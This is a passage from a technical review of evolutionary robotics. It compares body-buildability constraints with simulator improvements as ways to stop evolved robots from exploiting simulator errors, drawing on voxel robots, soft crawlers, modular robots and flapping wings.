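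The two reversed robots were also the best of the nine in reality, so they are not simulator exploits in the usual sense. But they show a limit of standard parts. The kit fixed the size, material and wall thickness of every cube, and the simulator used a matching lattice, yet the direction of travel still depended on the contact between silicone and cornstarch, which no rule about bodies covered.

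### A robot from ten design attempts

In *Efficient automatic design of robots*, Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023) designed a silicone robot using a search method other than evolution, then built it. Their simulator calculates how a small change in any part of the body would affect the robot's speed. The search uses these calculations to improve the whole design at once, whereas evolution tests random changes. It took ten attempts and less than 30 seconds on a laptop.

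The body is a flat sheet of up to 2,816 simulated particles on a regular grid, not a set of cubes that someone could assemble. The program moves 64 round holes and 64 patches of muscle through the sheet and can resize the holes. Starting from a random arrangement that hardly moved, the program produced a robot that traveled half a body length per second. In 100 runs from different starting points, the final robots averaged 0.45 body lengths per second and usually had two or three legs.

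Several steps separated the simulated body from the one the team cast in silicone:

- The simulated robot was 20 cm wide, and the physical one was 5 cm wide.
- Material became gradually softer towards the middle of a simulated hole. The team replaced this with a sharp edge between silicone and empty space.
- Muscle could reach the edge of the simulated body, but a real air bladder needs a wall around it. The team filled the outer 3 mm with passive silicone.
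- The simulated muscles pulsed about six times a second, while the real ones pulsed twice a second.

The team also ran the design process with the passive edge included from the start. From the same random starting body, it arrived at an identical final design, so the buildability rule did not reduce this robot's simulated speed. This result covers only one rule and one starting point, but it is a rare direct measurement of how a fabrication constraint affects performance.

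The physical test compared the optimised robot with a silicone copy of the random design it had started from. The optimised robot moved significantly farther on average in six one-minute runs than the random one did in five. This is good evidence that the improvement carried over to the physical robot. The test does not show that the robot reached its predicted speed, which would be about 2.5 cm per second for a robot 5 cm wide.

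Two features of the test made transfer easier. The team coated the robot and the surface in cornstarch to match the simulator's friction, whereas the usual approach is to adjust the simulator to match the world. They also placed the robot between two rails, because slight differences between its two halves made its path curve. Matthews and colleagues say the rails were not strictly necessary, but the rails prevented the kind of sideways error that the construction-kit study had measured.

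### Voxel research in 2026

Much of the current work on voxel robots is done only in simulation. De Bruin and colleagues ran 360 million simulated trials in Evolution Gym to compare ways for robots to learn from one another. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another study of evolving bodies and controllers together, uses the same simulator. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* that they simulate their robots because of the "prohibitive cost of physical fabrication".

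The materials in the 2019 kit cost only $12 per robot, so the labour and the controllers are more likely to be the obstacle. The kit's robots had one pulse of air shared by all their muscles, while an Evolution Gym robot usually has a separate signal for each muscle. De Bruin and colleagues put a small neural network in every voxel, which takes as input the speed and area of that voxel and its neighbours. A physical version would need sensors in each cube and a separate way to drive each muscle. The design would also have to be extended to three dimensions, since a robot in a two-dimensional simulator can't fall over sideways.

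Better search methods do not close the gap between simulated and real performance. In *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality*, Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, their method converges on the best possible designs, and they suggest that this largely ensures reliability in real-world use. But the proof concerns the simulated score, so if an exploit scores highest, the method is guaranteed to find the exploit. That would make it an excellent way to test the simulator, but the winning robot would still need to be built to show whether it works.

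Recent physical voxel robots are hard to find. The August 2026 paper by Song, Yang and colleagues cites air-driven robots from 2020 and 2023 and living ones from 2020 and 2021 as evidence that the gap between simulation and reality is narrowing. It names no physical voxel robot from 2025 or 2026. It may have missed one, but the robots that walked outdoors in 2025 were made of rigid modules with motors.

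## How far can a better or less trusted simulator go?

Many simulator errors remain even when robots follow fabrication rules and use standard parts, as the vibrating voxel robots and Golem's slipping crawlers showed. The alternative is to leave the body unrestricted and work on the simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues divide the methods into those that reduce the reality gap by making the simulation more realistic and those that overcome it by producing robots that work despite the mismatch. Their examples are mostly controllers for robots that already exist, and nearly all of these methods are harder to use when the body evolves too.

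### Repairing and calibrating the simulator

The most direct remedy is to fix each error that evolution uncovers, as Sims did with his collision code. This works well for outright bugs, but evolution may then find another, and someone has to notice it. A walker that gains 10% from a slightly wrong contact force is harder to spot than a creature that shoots through the water.

Other errors come from wrong numbers. System identification fits a simulator's parameters to measurements. An engineer records how the real robot moves under known commands, replays the commands in simulation, and adjusts quantities such as mass, friction and motor delay until the two motions agree. One measure of the remaining disagreement is the offline replay error,

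$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\|^2,$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's state, such as its position and joint angles, at step $t$ of $T$. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a trend towards repeating the fit as new data arrive from the real robot.

Adjusting a simulator's parameters won't help if its equations leave something out. A simulator that treats every part as rigid cannot represent a leg that bends. One response is to correct the simulator's predictions with a learned residual model, usually a neural network trained on the differences between simulated and real motion. Gao and colleagues, for example, trained a network to add corrective forces to a simulated air-driven arm. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) doubt that automatic corrections can supply everything missing. They find it hard to imagine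 an algorithm discovering a good model of fluid dynamics inside a rigid-body simulator.

Engineers can instead improve the simulator's equations to model deforming materials and compute contact in more detail, but the simulations then take longer to run. On one processor, 25,000 ten-second trials would take 29 days in a simulator that runs ten times slower than real time.

### Noise and domain randomisation

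An easier approach is to make the simulation less predictable, so that designs cannot depend on its details. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) on the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors. They built a simulation with parameters measured from the real robot, then evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles and seek light. The networks produced similar behaviour on the real robot, especially when simulated noise was about as strong as real noise.

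Noise works because it lowers the average score of an exploit that depends on precise conditions. Suppose an exploit scores 100 if a foot lands within a particular one-millimetre window and zero otherwise, while an ordinary gait scores 50 wherever the foot lands. Without noise, the exploit scores higher. If noise spreads the landings evenly over a ten-millimetre range that includes the window, the exploit succeeds one time in ten and averages 10 points, less than the ordinary gait.

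This kind of noise removes only the exploits that need precision. It could not correct Golem's simulated friction, which was wrong in the same way on every trial.

The noise model can also be wrong. Engineers usually give each simulated sensor an independent error. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that groups of real sensors can err together, and that adding such shared errors to the simulation improved transfer. This is probably because a controller can average away independent errors. Averaging eight sensors reduces an independent error by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, but does not reduce an error that all eight share. A controller evolved with independent noise may therefore rely on more accurate sensing than the real robot has.

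Jakobi later proposed hiding all badly modelled effects in an "envelope of noise". He had some success with a six-legged robot, but Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no general method for choosing what to vary and by how much. They consider making that choice especially difficult for walking robots.

Domain randomisation, which the metamachines' training used, applies the same idea to the simulator's parameters. Each trial draws a new set of values $\theta$ from a chosen distribution $p(\theta)$, and the design's score is its average over those draws:

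$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\left[f_{\text{sim}}(x;\theta)\right].$$

Aljalbout and colleagues count domain randomisation among the most widely used methods, with successes including robot hands, walking quadrupeds and champion-level racing drones. If a randomised value lasts for a whole trial, the robot has to cope with a floor that stays slippery, as well as with momentary disturbances.

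Randomisation depends on choosing a good range. Too narrow a range may miss the real values, while too wide a range favours cautious designs that work tolerably throughout it but never well. Some recent versions estimate the range from real data, and others widen it as the controller improves. But randomisation can only produce conditions that the simulator's equations allow. No combination of friction coefficients gave the right heading for all nine silicone voxel robots, so varying those coefficients would have exposed the robots only to simulated floors that behaved wrongly.

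### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed a method that accepts the simulator's errors and learns where they occur. They call it the transferability approach.

The test robot was a quadruped with eight motors, built from a commercial kit. Each motor followed a sine wave, and two numbers set the gait, one for the angle around which the motors swung and one for the size of the swing. The score was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs of evolution in simulation, the best controllers averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm on the real robot.

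With only two numbers to vary, the team could map the whole search space. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot (about 15 hours of walking) and another 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real map seemed to have only one. In one corner, controllers that scored very well in simulation hardly moved the real robot. Many other controllers moved the robot more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality. The simulator was good enough in part of the space, but simulated scores alone would not keep a search in that part.

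The transferability approach gives evolution a second objective, the estimated match between a controller's simulated and real motion. It works as follows:

1. Run a few controllers on the real robot and measure how far each path differs from the simulated one.
2. Use these results to predict the mismatch for untested controllers from three features of their simulated behaviour: distance covered, average body height and final heading.
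3. Evolve in simulation, favouring both a high score and a small predicted mismatch.
4. Every 20 generations, run the most unusual controller in the population on the real robot and update the predictions.
5. At the end, choose the highest-scoring controller whose predicted match is above a set threshold.

The predictions came from inverse distance weighting, which averages the known results and gives more weight to similar behaviours:

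$$\hat{T}(x) = \frac{\sum_i T_i / d(x,x_i)^p}{\sum_i 1/d(x,x_i)^p}.$$

Here $T_i$ is the measured match for tested controller $x_i$, $d$ is the difference between two controllers' simulated behaviours, and $p$ is a positive power, often 2.

Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting the real score directly is harder, because the prediction would have to reproduce the physics of a walking robot from a handful of tests. Recognising an untrustworthy simulation can be much simpler. For example, if simulated robots sometimes bounce unrealistically when they hit the ground, a limit on body height will identify them. Such a limit would have caught Sims's corner-striking jumpers, but also any creature that jumped by pushing off with its legs.

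With about ten real trials per run, the transferability approach produced controllers that travelled farther on the real robot than those from any other method tested. The other methods included evolving directly on the robot for 20 trials, tuning a simulated winner on the robot, and predicting the real score. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that one solution found with this approach travelled 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality.

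The approach was reliable, but it did not find the best controllers in the quadruped's search space. Those controllers covered about 1.5 metres in both simulation and reality. Nygaard, Howard and Glette (2020), in *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible*, argue that the best solutions often exploit the robot's dynamics, which are also the hardest to simulate. Avoiding the regions with a large reality gap, they write, "often removes most of the high performing individuals".

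### Why changing the body makes this harder

An engineer can measure the one robot that matters when its body is fixed, but an evolving body requires a simulator that is accurate for thousands of bodies nobody has built. Selection also favours bodies whose performance the simulator overestimates.

A good fit to existing bodies does not guarantee this, because different parameters can produce the same motion. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block, where high resistance could mean a heavy block, high friction or both. The force needed to push a block steadily across a level floor is

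$$F = \mu m g,$$

where $m$ is its mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A 1 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a 2 kg block with a coefficient of 0.2 both need 3.9 newtons. Measurements of steady pushing cannot distinguish them. But if evolution gives the robot an arm that lifts the block, the first needs 9.8 newtons and the second 19.6. A simulator fitted to the wrong pair would predict every push correctly and still approve an arm that is half as strong as it needs to be.

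A new body can also make a previously unimportant parameter matter. The friction of a robot's belly has no effect while it walks on its feet, but it may determine the speed of a descendant that slides. If an engineer randomises only the foot friction, evolution can still produce sliders that exploit an error in the simulated belly friction.

One option is to build the current winners, measure them, correct the simulator and evolve again. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend a similar cycle for controllers. They also cite evidence that a model accurate near high-scoring behaviour can be more useful than one that is equally accurate everywhere. The cycle is harder to apply to evolved bodies because someone has to build each new body before measuring it, whereas a new controller for the quadruped needed only a ten-second trial. Quickly assembled modules therefore make this correction much more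 practical than printed parts do.

The transferability approach could in principle cover many bodies, because it bases its predictions on simulated behaviour instead of controller settings. But the quadruped experiment used only one body, so it does not show whether a mismatch measured on one shape predicts the mismatch on another.

A simulator used to choose between bodies needs to rank them correctly more than it needs to predict exact distances. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a check proposed by Kadian and colleagues, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. It is the ordinary correlation between simulated and real scores across a set of designs, and a value of 1 means that real scores rise in exact proportion to simulated ones. For Golem's three robots, the coefficient is about −0.8 using scale-corrected distances, though three robots are a tiny sample.

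### Soft crawlers simulated part by part

Schaff, Sedal and Walter (2022), in *Soft Robots Learn to Crawl*, made a serious attempt to simulate a whole family of bodies accurately. Each robot was a disk with eight places for legs, of which between three and six held one. The legs were PneuNets, hollow silicone fingers that bend when inflated, and each connected to one of three pressure regulators. The number of possible designs is

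$$\sum_{k=3}^{6}\binom{8}{k}3^k = 41{,}202,$$

where $k$ is the number of legs. Swapping the regulators' labels does not change the robot, which leaves 6,972 different designs.

The team modelled the silicone with finite elements, the method Collins and Howard used to check their printed legs for breakage. A mesh of pieces fine enough to be accurate is far too slow for a search that needs thousands of trials, so the team sped up the simulation in two ways. First, they recorded snapshots of a leg in many bent positions and extracted a small set of deformation patterns that could be combined to approximate all of them:

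$$q = q_0 + \Phi\alpha.$$

Here $q$ lists the positions of all the points in the mesh, $q_0$ lists their positions at rest, the columns of $\Phi$ are the patterns, and $\alpha$ is a short list of the amounts of each pattern. The simulator then solves only for $\alpha$. Second, it estimated the internal forces from a small sample of the mesh instead of computing all of them.

Preparing such a model takes a lot of computation, so the team could not do it for all 6,972 robots. They prepared one leg and attached copies of it to the disk, whose coarse mesh was already fast enough. A leg bends differently depending on where the other legs are, so they took snapshots from 256 designs, each with legs in a different set of places, and pushed each leg to its pressure limits. They compared the fast model with the full one in four test animations.

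The fast model is reliable only for deformations that resemble its snapshots, so a design that bends in a new way could benefit from an error in the model. Schaff and colleagues warn that inaccuracies "may be exploited during optimization to result in invalid design-control pairs".

They searched with reinforcement learning instead of evolution. A single neural network controlled every design. It received a description of the robot and the last four pressure commands, and chose the next pressures. It had no sensor readings, so any response to the floor had to come from the soft body itself. The program picked design $\omega$ for a trial with probability

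$$p(\omega) = \frac{e^{\beta R_\omega}}{\sum_{\omega'} e^{\beta R_{\omega'}}},$$

where $R_\omega$ is the distance the design covered in its latest trial. For the first fifth of training, $\beta$ was zero, which made all designs equally likely. The program then adjusted $\beta$ to concentrate the trials on the better designs until only one remained. The search used about 50,000 trials and took eight days on a 32-core computer. That is an average of only seven trials per design, which was possible because the designs shared a controller.

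To calibrate the simulator, Schaff and colleagues inflated one real leg to ten different pressures and found the simulated pressures that produced the same bends. They fitted a straight line to these pairs and used it to convert every command. They report that this greatly improved transfer. The calibration took little work because measurements of one leg applied to every robot in the set.

Other settings were less realistic. The team multiplied the measured masses by 2.5 to keep the simulation stable. They set Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material narrows when stretched, to 0.2, although silicone's is close to 0.5. They chose the friction coefficient by eye to imitate how a hand-designed robot stuck and slipped when all its legs inflated together.

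That hand-designed robot was also the baseline for the experiment. It had four legs and followed a standard crawling gait, in which the front and hind pairs of legs inflate in sine waves with a delay between them. The team tried delays from zero to half a cycle and kept the best one.

They then built the five best designs from the search and ran each five times, for 20 seconds at a time, with no further tuning. All five crawled forwards. Four beat the hand-designed robot and the fifth roughly equalled it. The best travelled 2.3 times as far as the hand-designed robot. Its lopsided body rolls to one side as it moves, which partly lifts the front leg and lets the leg slip forwards instead of pushing the robot back. This robot slid back 0.7 cm per step, compared with 1.2 cm for the hand-designed one.

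The factor of 2.3 reflects differences in control as well as in the body. The hand-designed robot used two regulators and a gait with one tuned delay, while the search had three regulators and a trained network. Training the same kind of network on the hand-designed body would show how much of the improvement came from control.

The first- and fourth-ranked designs came within a centimetre of their simulated distances, after allowing for variation between runs. The other three fell well short. Their gaits begin by inflating the hind legs while the front legs hold the robot in place. The front legs hardly slipped in simulation, but in reality they slid backwards, so the robots lost distance with every step. Golem's crawlers had failed in much the same way 22 years earlier. Although the newer simulator modelled the body's deformation far better, it still did not accurately predict the body's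 grip on the floor.

The simulator made the opposite mistake with the hand-designed robot, which travelled farther in reality than predicted. The team had chosen the friction coefficient by watching this same body, but the simulator still mispredicted its gait when the legs moved at different times. The calibration did not carry over from one movement to another, even though the body's shape had not changed.

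Underestimates matter because nobody builds a design that the simulator rates badly. Schaff and colleagues explain that symmetrical crawlers depend on small differences in friction, which the simulator models poorly. Four of the five winning bodies were asymmetrical. These bodies work, but the search may also have discarded good symmetrical ones that the simulator underrated.

### Evolution on a physical robot

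Testing every candidate on real hardware avoids both kinds of error. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) did this in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, using the quadruped whose motorised legs change length. Evolution set eight gait parameters and could extend the middle segment of each leg by up to 25 mm and the lowest by up to 95 mm. Selecting for both speed and stability produced a range of compromises between them.

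In each trial, the robot walked up to 1.5 metres forwards and then back, which took at most a minute including adjustments. The team ran evolution three times with eight generations of eight candidates, for a total of 192 trials. They then repeated the experiment at a lower voltage, which reduced the motors' strength and speed by about a fifth.

At full voltage, the fastest robots reached about 9 metres per minute, compared with just over 6 at low voltage. The two groups performed similarly at slow and moderate speeds. The legs were also shorter at low voltage, using an average of 35% of the available extension, compared with 50% at full voltage. This is a sensible response to weaker motors, because shorter legs trade speed for force, like a lower gear.

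The scores were also repeatable. The team retested five robots from the full-voltage runs ten times each on a different day, and their average speeds were within about 3% of those recorded during evolution. By comparison, Mouret and colleagues' simulated winners covered about two-thirds less distance on the real robot than in simulation.

But a robot can still adapt too closely to its test conditions. When the team ran the fastest of the five at the lower voltage without evolving it again, it lost 38% of its speed. A robot that evolves with a fresh power supply may therefore perform worse as its battery runs down. In a later experiment described by Nygaard and colleagues, ten runs of just under two hours each produced significantly different bodies on two types of carpet. The evolved robots did better on unfamiliar surfaces that resembled the carpet they had evolved on.

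Physical trials are also slow. In the voltage experiments, a person had to step in every one to five minutes because the robot had fallen or neared the edge of the test area. At a minute per trial, 25,000 trials would take 17 days of continuous walking and increasingly wear down the motors and gears. The robot can change only its leg lengths, so trials on it cannot show whether six legs would be better than four.

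## Does constraining the body stop exploits better than improving the simulator?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether constraining the body stops exploits better than improving the simulator. A direct test would require evolving robots under loose and strict body rules, each in a crude and an improved simulator, and then building them. *Learning Directed Locomotion in Modular Robots with Evolvable Morphologies* (Lan, De Carlo and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of studies in the field had built evolved bodies. Of the 24 earlier transfer studies that Kriegman and colleagues listed in 2019, 15 used a single body.

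Any answer has to be inferred from partial experiments, such as those that vary only the body constraints or only the simulator. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) applies several strengths of a manufacturability penalty to the same crawling task and reports performance, body complexity and material cost, none of which measures the reality gap. In the silicone-cube study, Kriegman and colleagues changed the simulated friction and resolution but kept the same nine physical robots.

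### Six bodies in one simulator

If limiting the body protects against simulator errors, some bodies should transfer better than others from the same simulator. *Robots Need Some Education* (Van Diggelen, 2025) describes a test of six modular robots, chosen from 1,000 previously evolved designs to differ widely in traits such as size, symmetry and number of limbs. All six used the same parts: a core with the computer and battery, plus plastic bricks and motorised hinges, joined by screws.

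For each body, the team evolved controllers in 31 separate runs. At every tenth generation, they ran the median of the 31 best controllers three times on the physical robot. They also tested the best controller from all the runs.

The average gap was 1.04 cm per second for the gecko robot and 1.09 for the spider, which both walked on four limbs. The gap for the other four robots was between 1.82 and 2.27. Two of those, the salamander and a compact robot called Blokky, exploited errors in the simulated contact forces to slide across the floor. Using standard modules did not prevent this, but a rule against those two shapes would have.

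It is hard to know in advance which shapes to forbid. More symmetrical bodies tended to have smaller gaps, and a line fitted to the six averages predicts a gap of 2.2 cm per second for no symmetry and 1.1 for perfect symmetry. But the simulator used for the soft crawlers handled symmetrical bodies particularly poorly, so requiring symmetry could have made that project worse.

The team also tried penalising vertical motion. They repeated an earlier experiment that evolved bodies and controllers together, but multiplied each score by $1 - v/4$, where $v$ is the vertical speed of the robot's centre of mass in cm per second, and gave zero to any robot with $v$ above 4. The final population shifted towards shapes with a smaller predicted gap, but that prediction came from trends through only six bodies, and the team built none of the new ones. The penalty is also puzzling because it favours robots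 that stay level, as sliders do, while the gecko and spider had transferred better when they stepped.

A robot's performance outside simulation depends on the floor as well as the body. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics*, Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2024) built six ARE robots that had scored almost equally in simulation, each visiting 14 to 18 of 64 floor tiles. On the real floor, wheeled robots got stuck at the edges of the tiles and generally lost more of their simulated performance than legged ones. Banning wheels would therefore have reduced the average gap between simulation and reality. But when the team tried 100 variations of each controller on the physical robots, the wheeled ones seemed to improve most, and the researchers expect that selection after this tuning would favour wheels.

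### Thirteen evolved wings

Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, measured how transfer changes as bodies become more complex. They built 16 flapping wings, 13 evolved and three designed by hand. Each had a carbon-fibre spar and a thin plastic skin, cost about a dollar in materials and took two hours to assemble. A test rig flapped every wing five times a second and measured its lift, so only the body varied.

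The simulator treated a wing as a row of flat blades joined by elastic hinges and added up the air forces on them. Rosser and colleagues defined complexity as

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{B}{B_{\max}} + \frac{S}{S_{\max}}\right),$$

where $B$ is the number of blades, $S$ is the span, and the maxima come from the whole set of designs. Every blade adds its own small error, so they expected predictions to get steadily worse as $C$ rose.

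The results did not follow that pattern. The seven evolved wings with complexity up to 0.62 averaged 6.9 grams of lift, more than the predicted 5.0. The six above 0.7 averaged 3.1 grams instead of 11.3. Rosser and colleagues describe the error below about 0.6 as small, within 20% of the highest simulated lift, but two evolved wings in that range exceeded their predicted lift by 28% and 52% of that maximum. The researchers think these wings benefited from wake capture, in which a wing gains lift from air it disturbed on the previous stroke. The simulator left this effect out, and the researchers did not test the explanation.

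Size may explain the failures better than complexity does. Two of the wings had three blades each, but one was 393 mm long and the other 479 mm. The shorter wing produced 7.2 of its predicted 8.0 grams, while the longer one produced only 2.3 of its predicted 12.3 grams.

These wings allow a rough comparison of the two remedies. Suppose a team could choose only one of the 13 evolved wings:

| Method of choosing | Simulated lift (g) | Real lift (g) |
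|---|---|---|
| Highest simulated lift | 13.9 | 4.4 |
| Highest simulated lift with complexity below 0.65 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Highest lift in a perfect simulator | 10.1 | 10.1 |

The body limit recovers about half of the lost lift. A cap on complexity alone could not have selected the wing that a perfect simulator would choose, because that wing had the lowest score of all 13 in the actual simulator, at 2.9 grams, and the simpler wings around it scored higher. The comparison makes both remedies look better than they would be in practice, since setting the cap at 0.65 would have required building some wings first and no perfect simulator exists.

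The wings are also evidence against the objection by Nygaard and colleagues that avoiding badly simulated regions often removes the best performers, because every wing above the cap produced less real lift than every evolved wing below it. The wheeled ARE robots fit the objection better, since they transferred poorly at first and then improved the most.

### Why the built robots cannot settle it

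Most projects limited the body, the motion and the simulator's influence together:

| Robots | Body limits | Motion limits | Simulator measures | Result once built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golem's three crawlers | Printable bars and joints | Balanced motion only; no sensors | Noise; constants for the printed plastic | All crawled, covering 27% to 99.7% of the predicted distance |
| 30 EMERGE robots | Standard modules with magnets | Fixed sine waves | Limit on connector load; no noise during evolution | About two-thirds of the noisy simulated distance |
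| Three legged metamachines | Standard modules with bolts | Target speed; limits on joint speed and torque | Measured torque curve; random mass, friction and delay | All walked outdoors |
| Nine silicone-cube robots | Eight-cell lattice | All muscles pulsed together | Friction tuning only after the tests | Best two identified, but both moved backwards |
| Six xenobots of one design | Layered tissue; limits on gaps and muscle | Slower contractions with random timing | Buoyancy and drag added after the first round | Five moved in the predicted direction |
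| Five soft crawlers | Disk with three to six standard legs | Three shared air supplies | Detailed deformation; pressure calibrated on one leg | All crawled, two close to the predicted distance |
| Six screwed-together modular robots | Standard modules | Rhythmic joint movements | Standard physics engine | Average gaps of 1.04 to 2.27 cm per second |
| 13 evolved wings | Spar, sprung ribs and thin skin | One fixed flapping motion | Simplified air forces | Simpler wings beat predictions; larger ones fell far short |

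The metamachines had the most thorough simulator measures and transferred well, which is some evidence for improving the simulator. But they also had strong bolts and controllers that could sense and correct a turn, so the table does not show which of these mattered most. Golem's result is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because its balanced motion would have ruled out momentum exploits for any body.

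The table is also biased because it includes only robots that could be built, so all of them satisfied some buildability rule. Hardware tests can therefore show what happens when a rule becomes stricter, but not what would have happened to bodies that no available process could make.

### The argument for body limits

A body rule can remove an exploit that nobody has noticed, whereas a programmer has to find a simulator error before correcting it. For example, the ARE viability test would have rejected overlapping organs even if nobody had known about the bug. A rule can also remove a whole region of designs at once, as a cap on complexity would have removed the region containing the six overrated wings.

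Constraining the body stops exploits only if the constraint rules out the bodies that the simulator gets wrong. The vibrating voxel robots, for example, would have been among the easiest to make, so a buildability rule would probably have allowed them. A rule that excludes overhangs because they are hard to print may miss most of the simulator's errors, since simulators have trouble modeling contact.

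Limiting the parts also makes errors easier to measure. Calibrating one soft leg was enough for thousands of possible crawlers, whereas free-form bodies might have needed a measurement for each new limb. But we can't tell from measuring a part how well it will grip the floor, and the crawlers' front legs slipped.

A stronger argument is that a team can learn from a failed prediction only if it can build the body. The xenobot team, for example, corrected its simulation after seeing how the first organisms moved. Buchanan and colleagues know of no earlier project that fed hardware results back into the evolution of bodies in this way. On this view, a buildability rule is partly a way to improve the simulator, because it limits evolution to bodies that the team can build and use to find the simulator's errors.

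### The argument for a better simulator

Even the strictest body limit, allowing only one body, does not stop exploits. Mouret and colleagues evolved controllers for a quadruped with a fixed body, and on the real robot the best ones covered less than a third of their simulated distance. The standard deviation of the distance rose from 55 mm in simulation to 425 mm on the real robot, which was more than the average distance it covered. The body was buildable in every run, so the difference came from how the controllers moved it.

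Correcting the simulator's collision code or time step applies to every body, including ones that have not evolved yet. It also leaves good designs in the search, whereas a rule such as the minimum size for voxel robots may exclude some.

The silicone-cube robots are the clearest counterexample, because the fault probably lay in the friction law itself, which tuning could not correct. An engineer would have to know what the law was missing before adding it. Buchanan and colleagues also point out that calibration becomes much harder when every body interacts with the ground differently.

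Even a well-calibrated simulator can become inaccurate over time. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model batteries, whose voltage depends on load, temperature and age. Requiring spare motor capacity in every body would guard against low voltage without a battery model, though the extra weight would slow some robots.

### How much luck does selection add?

To compare how constraining the body and improving the simulator deal with chance errors, suppose $N$ designs are equally good in reality and the simulator adds an independent error $e_i$ to the score of each. The errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The winning design then wins only because of its error.

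Let $M$ be the largest error. For any positive number $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{tM}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{te_i}\right] = N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest term cannot exceed the sum of all the terms. Taking logarithms and choosing the value of $t$ that gives the tightest limit, $\sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, leads to

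$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

| Search | Upper bound on the winner's expected error |
|---|---|
| 100,000 designs, about as many as in a Golem run | $4.8\sigma$ |
| 10,000 designs, after a rule removes 90% at random | $4.3\sigma$ |
| 6,561 designs, as in the silicone-cube search | $4.2\sigma$ |
| 100,000 designs with half the simulator error | $2.4\sigma$ |

Removing designs at random hardly helps, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. To help as much as halving the simulator's error, a random rule would have to cut 100,000 designs to about 18. The bound is slightly loose, and the exact averages give about 40. If errors were equally likely everywhere, improving the simulator would clearly be the better choice.

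But errors are larger for some designs than for others, as the wings showed. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point for 99,000 designs and 5 points for the other 1,000. The bound for the badly simulated group is 18.6 points, and halving every error reduces it to 9.3. A rule that removes just those 1,000 designs leaves a bound of 4.8, so excluding 1% of the bodies lowers the bound more than making the simulator twice as accurate. A rule that instead removed 90,000 of the well-simulated designs would leave the bound at 18.6.

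Evolution also breaks the assumption of independent errors, because it builds on the errors of earlier winners and can reach much larger ones than random sampling would. But related designs share errors, which leaves fewer independent chances of a lucky score. The result varied between Van Diggelen's robots. The salamander's gap grew by about 0.011 cm per second with each generation, or roughly 1.1 cm per second over a full run, while Blokky's hardly changed, apparently because its shape exploited the simulator from the start.

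Rare, large errors, like the bug that threw Sims's jumpers into the air, do not follow a bell curve and cause a different problem. Suppose one design in 10,000 triggers a bug that scores higher than any legitimate gait. A random sample of 100,000 designs will almost certainly contain at least one. If a body rule unrelated to the bug removes 90% of the designs, the chance is still 63%, and one is enough for evolution to start copying. Halving the simulator's ordinary errors does not change those odds. The exploit disappears only if someone fixes that bug or forbids every body that can trigger it.

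## Which ways of moving are lost when bodies must be buildable?

A rule that forbids every body that can trigger a bug will usually forbid some good bodies too. The loss depends on how well those bodies would have performed if built.

Some of the lost motion works only because of simulator errors, like that of Sims's twitching swimmers, so no useful designs disappear with it. Other motion obeys real physics but needs a body that no current fabrication process can make. Still other motion needs a body that people could build today, but not from the parts the project uses. A wheeled robot, for example, is easy to make, but not from Golem's bars and ball joints.

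The price of a body rule, defined earlier as the best real score among all bodies minus the best among buildable ones, can be split in the same way. Let $M$ be the set of bodies that at least one existing process can make. It contains $B$, the set that the project's own process can make. Then the price is

$$\left(\max_{X} f_{\text{real}} - \max_{M} f_{\text{real}}\right) + \left(\max_{M} f_{\text{real}} - \max_{B} f_{\text{real}}\right).$$

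The first bracket is the loss from fabrication limits, and the second is the loss from the choice of parts. Simulator exploits add to neither because they score low in reality. In the invented example with four bodies, the best body scored 58 in reality and the best buildable one scored 48. If another workshop could make a body that scores 55, three of the ten lost points would come from fabrication limits and seven from the choice of parts, and the project could recover those seven by changing its kit.

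### What particular rules exclude

| Rule | Robots | Motion it excludes | Reason for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every link is a cylinder | Legged metamachines | Pushing with broad feet or hooking with claws | Standard parts |
| The grid is two cells wide | Silicone-cube kit | Stepping on thin legs | Simple to simulate and build |
| Muscles cannot shrink below their resting size | Silicone-cube kit | Pulling past the resting length | Silicone walls buckle under suction |
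| All muscles pulse together | Silicone-cube kit, foam robot | Gaits in which muscles take turns | One air supply |
| No parts overlap with every joint at zero | Legged metamachines | Any gait of a body that has to start folded | Simple test |

Most of these rules reflect a choice of parts or tests. The links contain no motor or electronics, so anyone with a 3D printer and a screwdriver can replace the cylinders with other shapes, as Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, another version of the metamachine study. But some shapes would stop a severed module from rolling away by itself, which is a reason to keep the cylinders.

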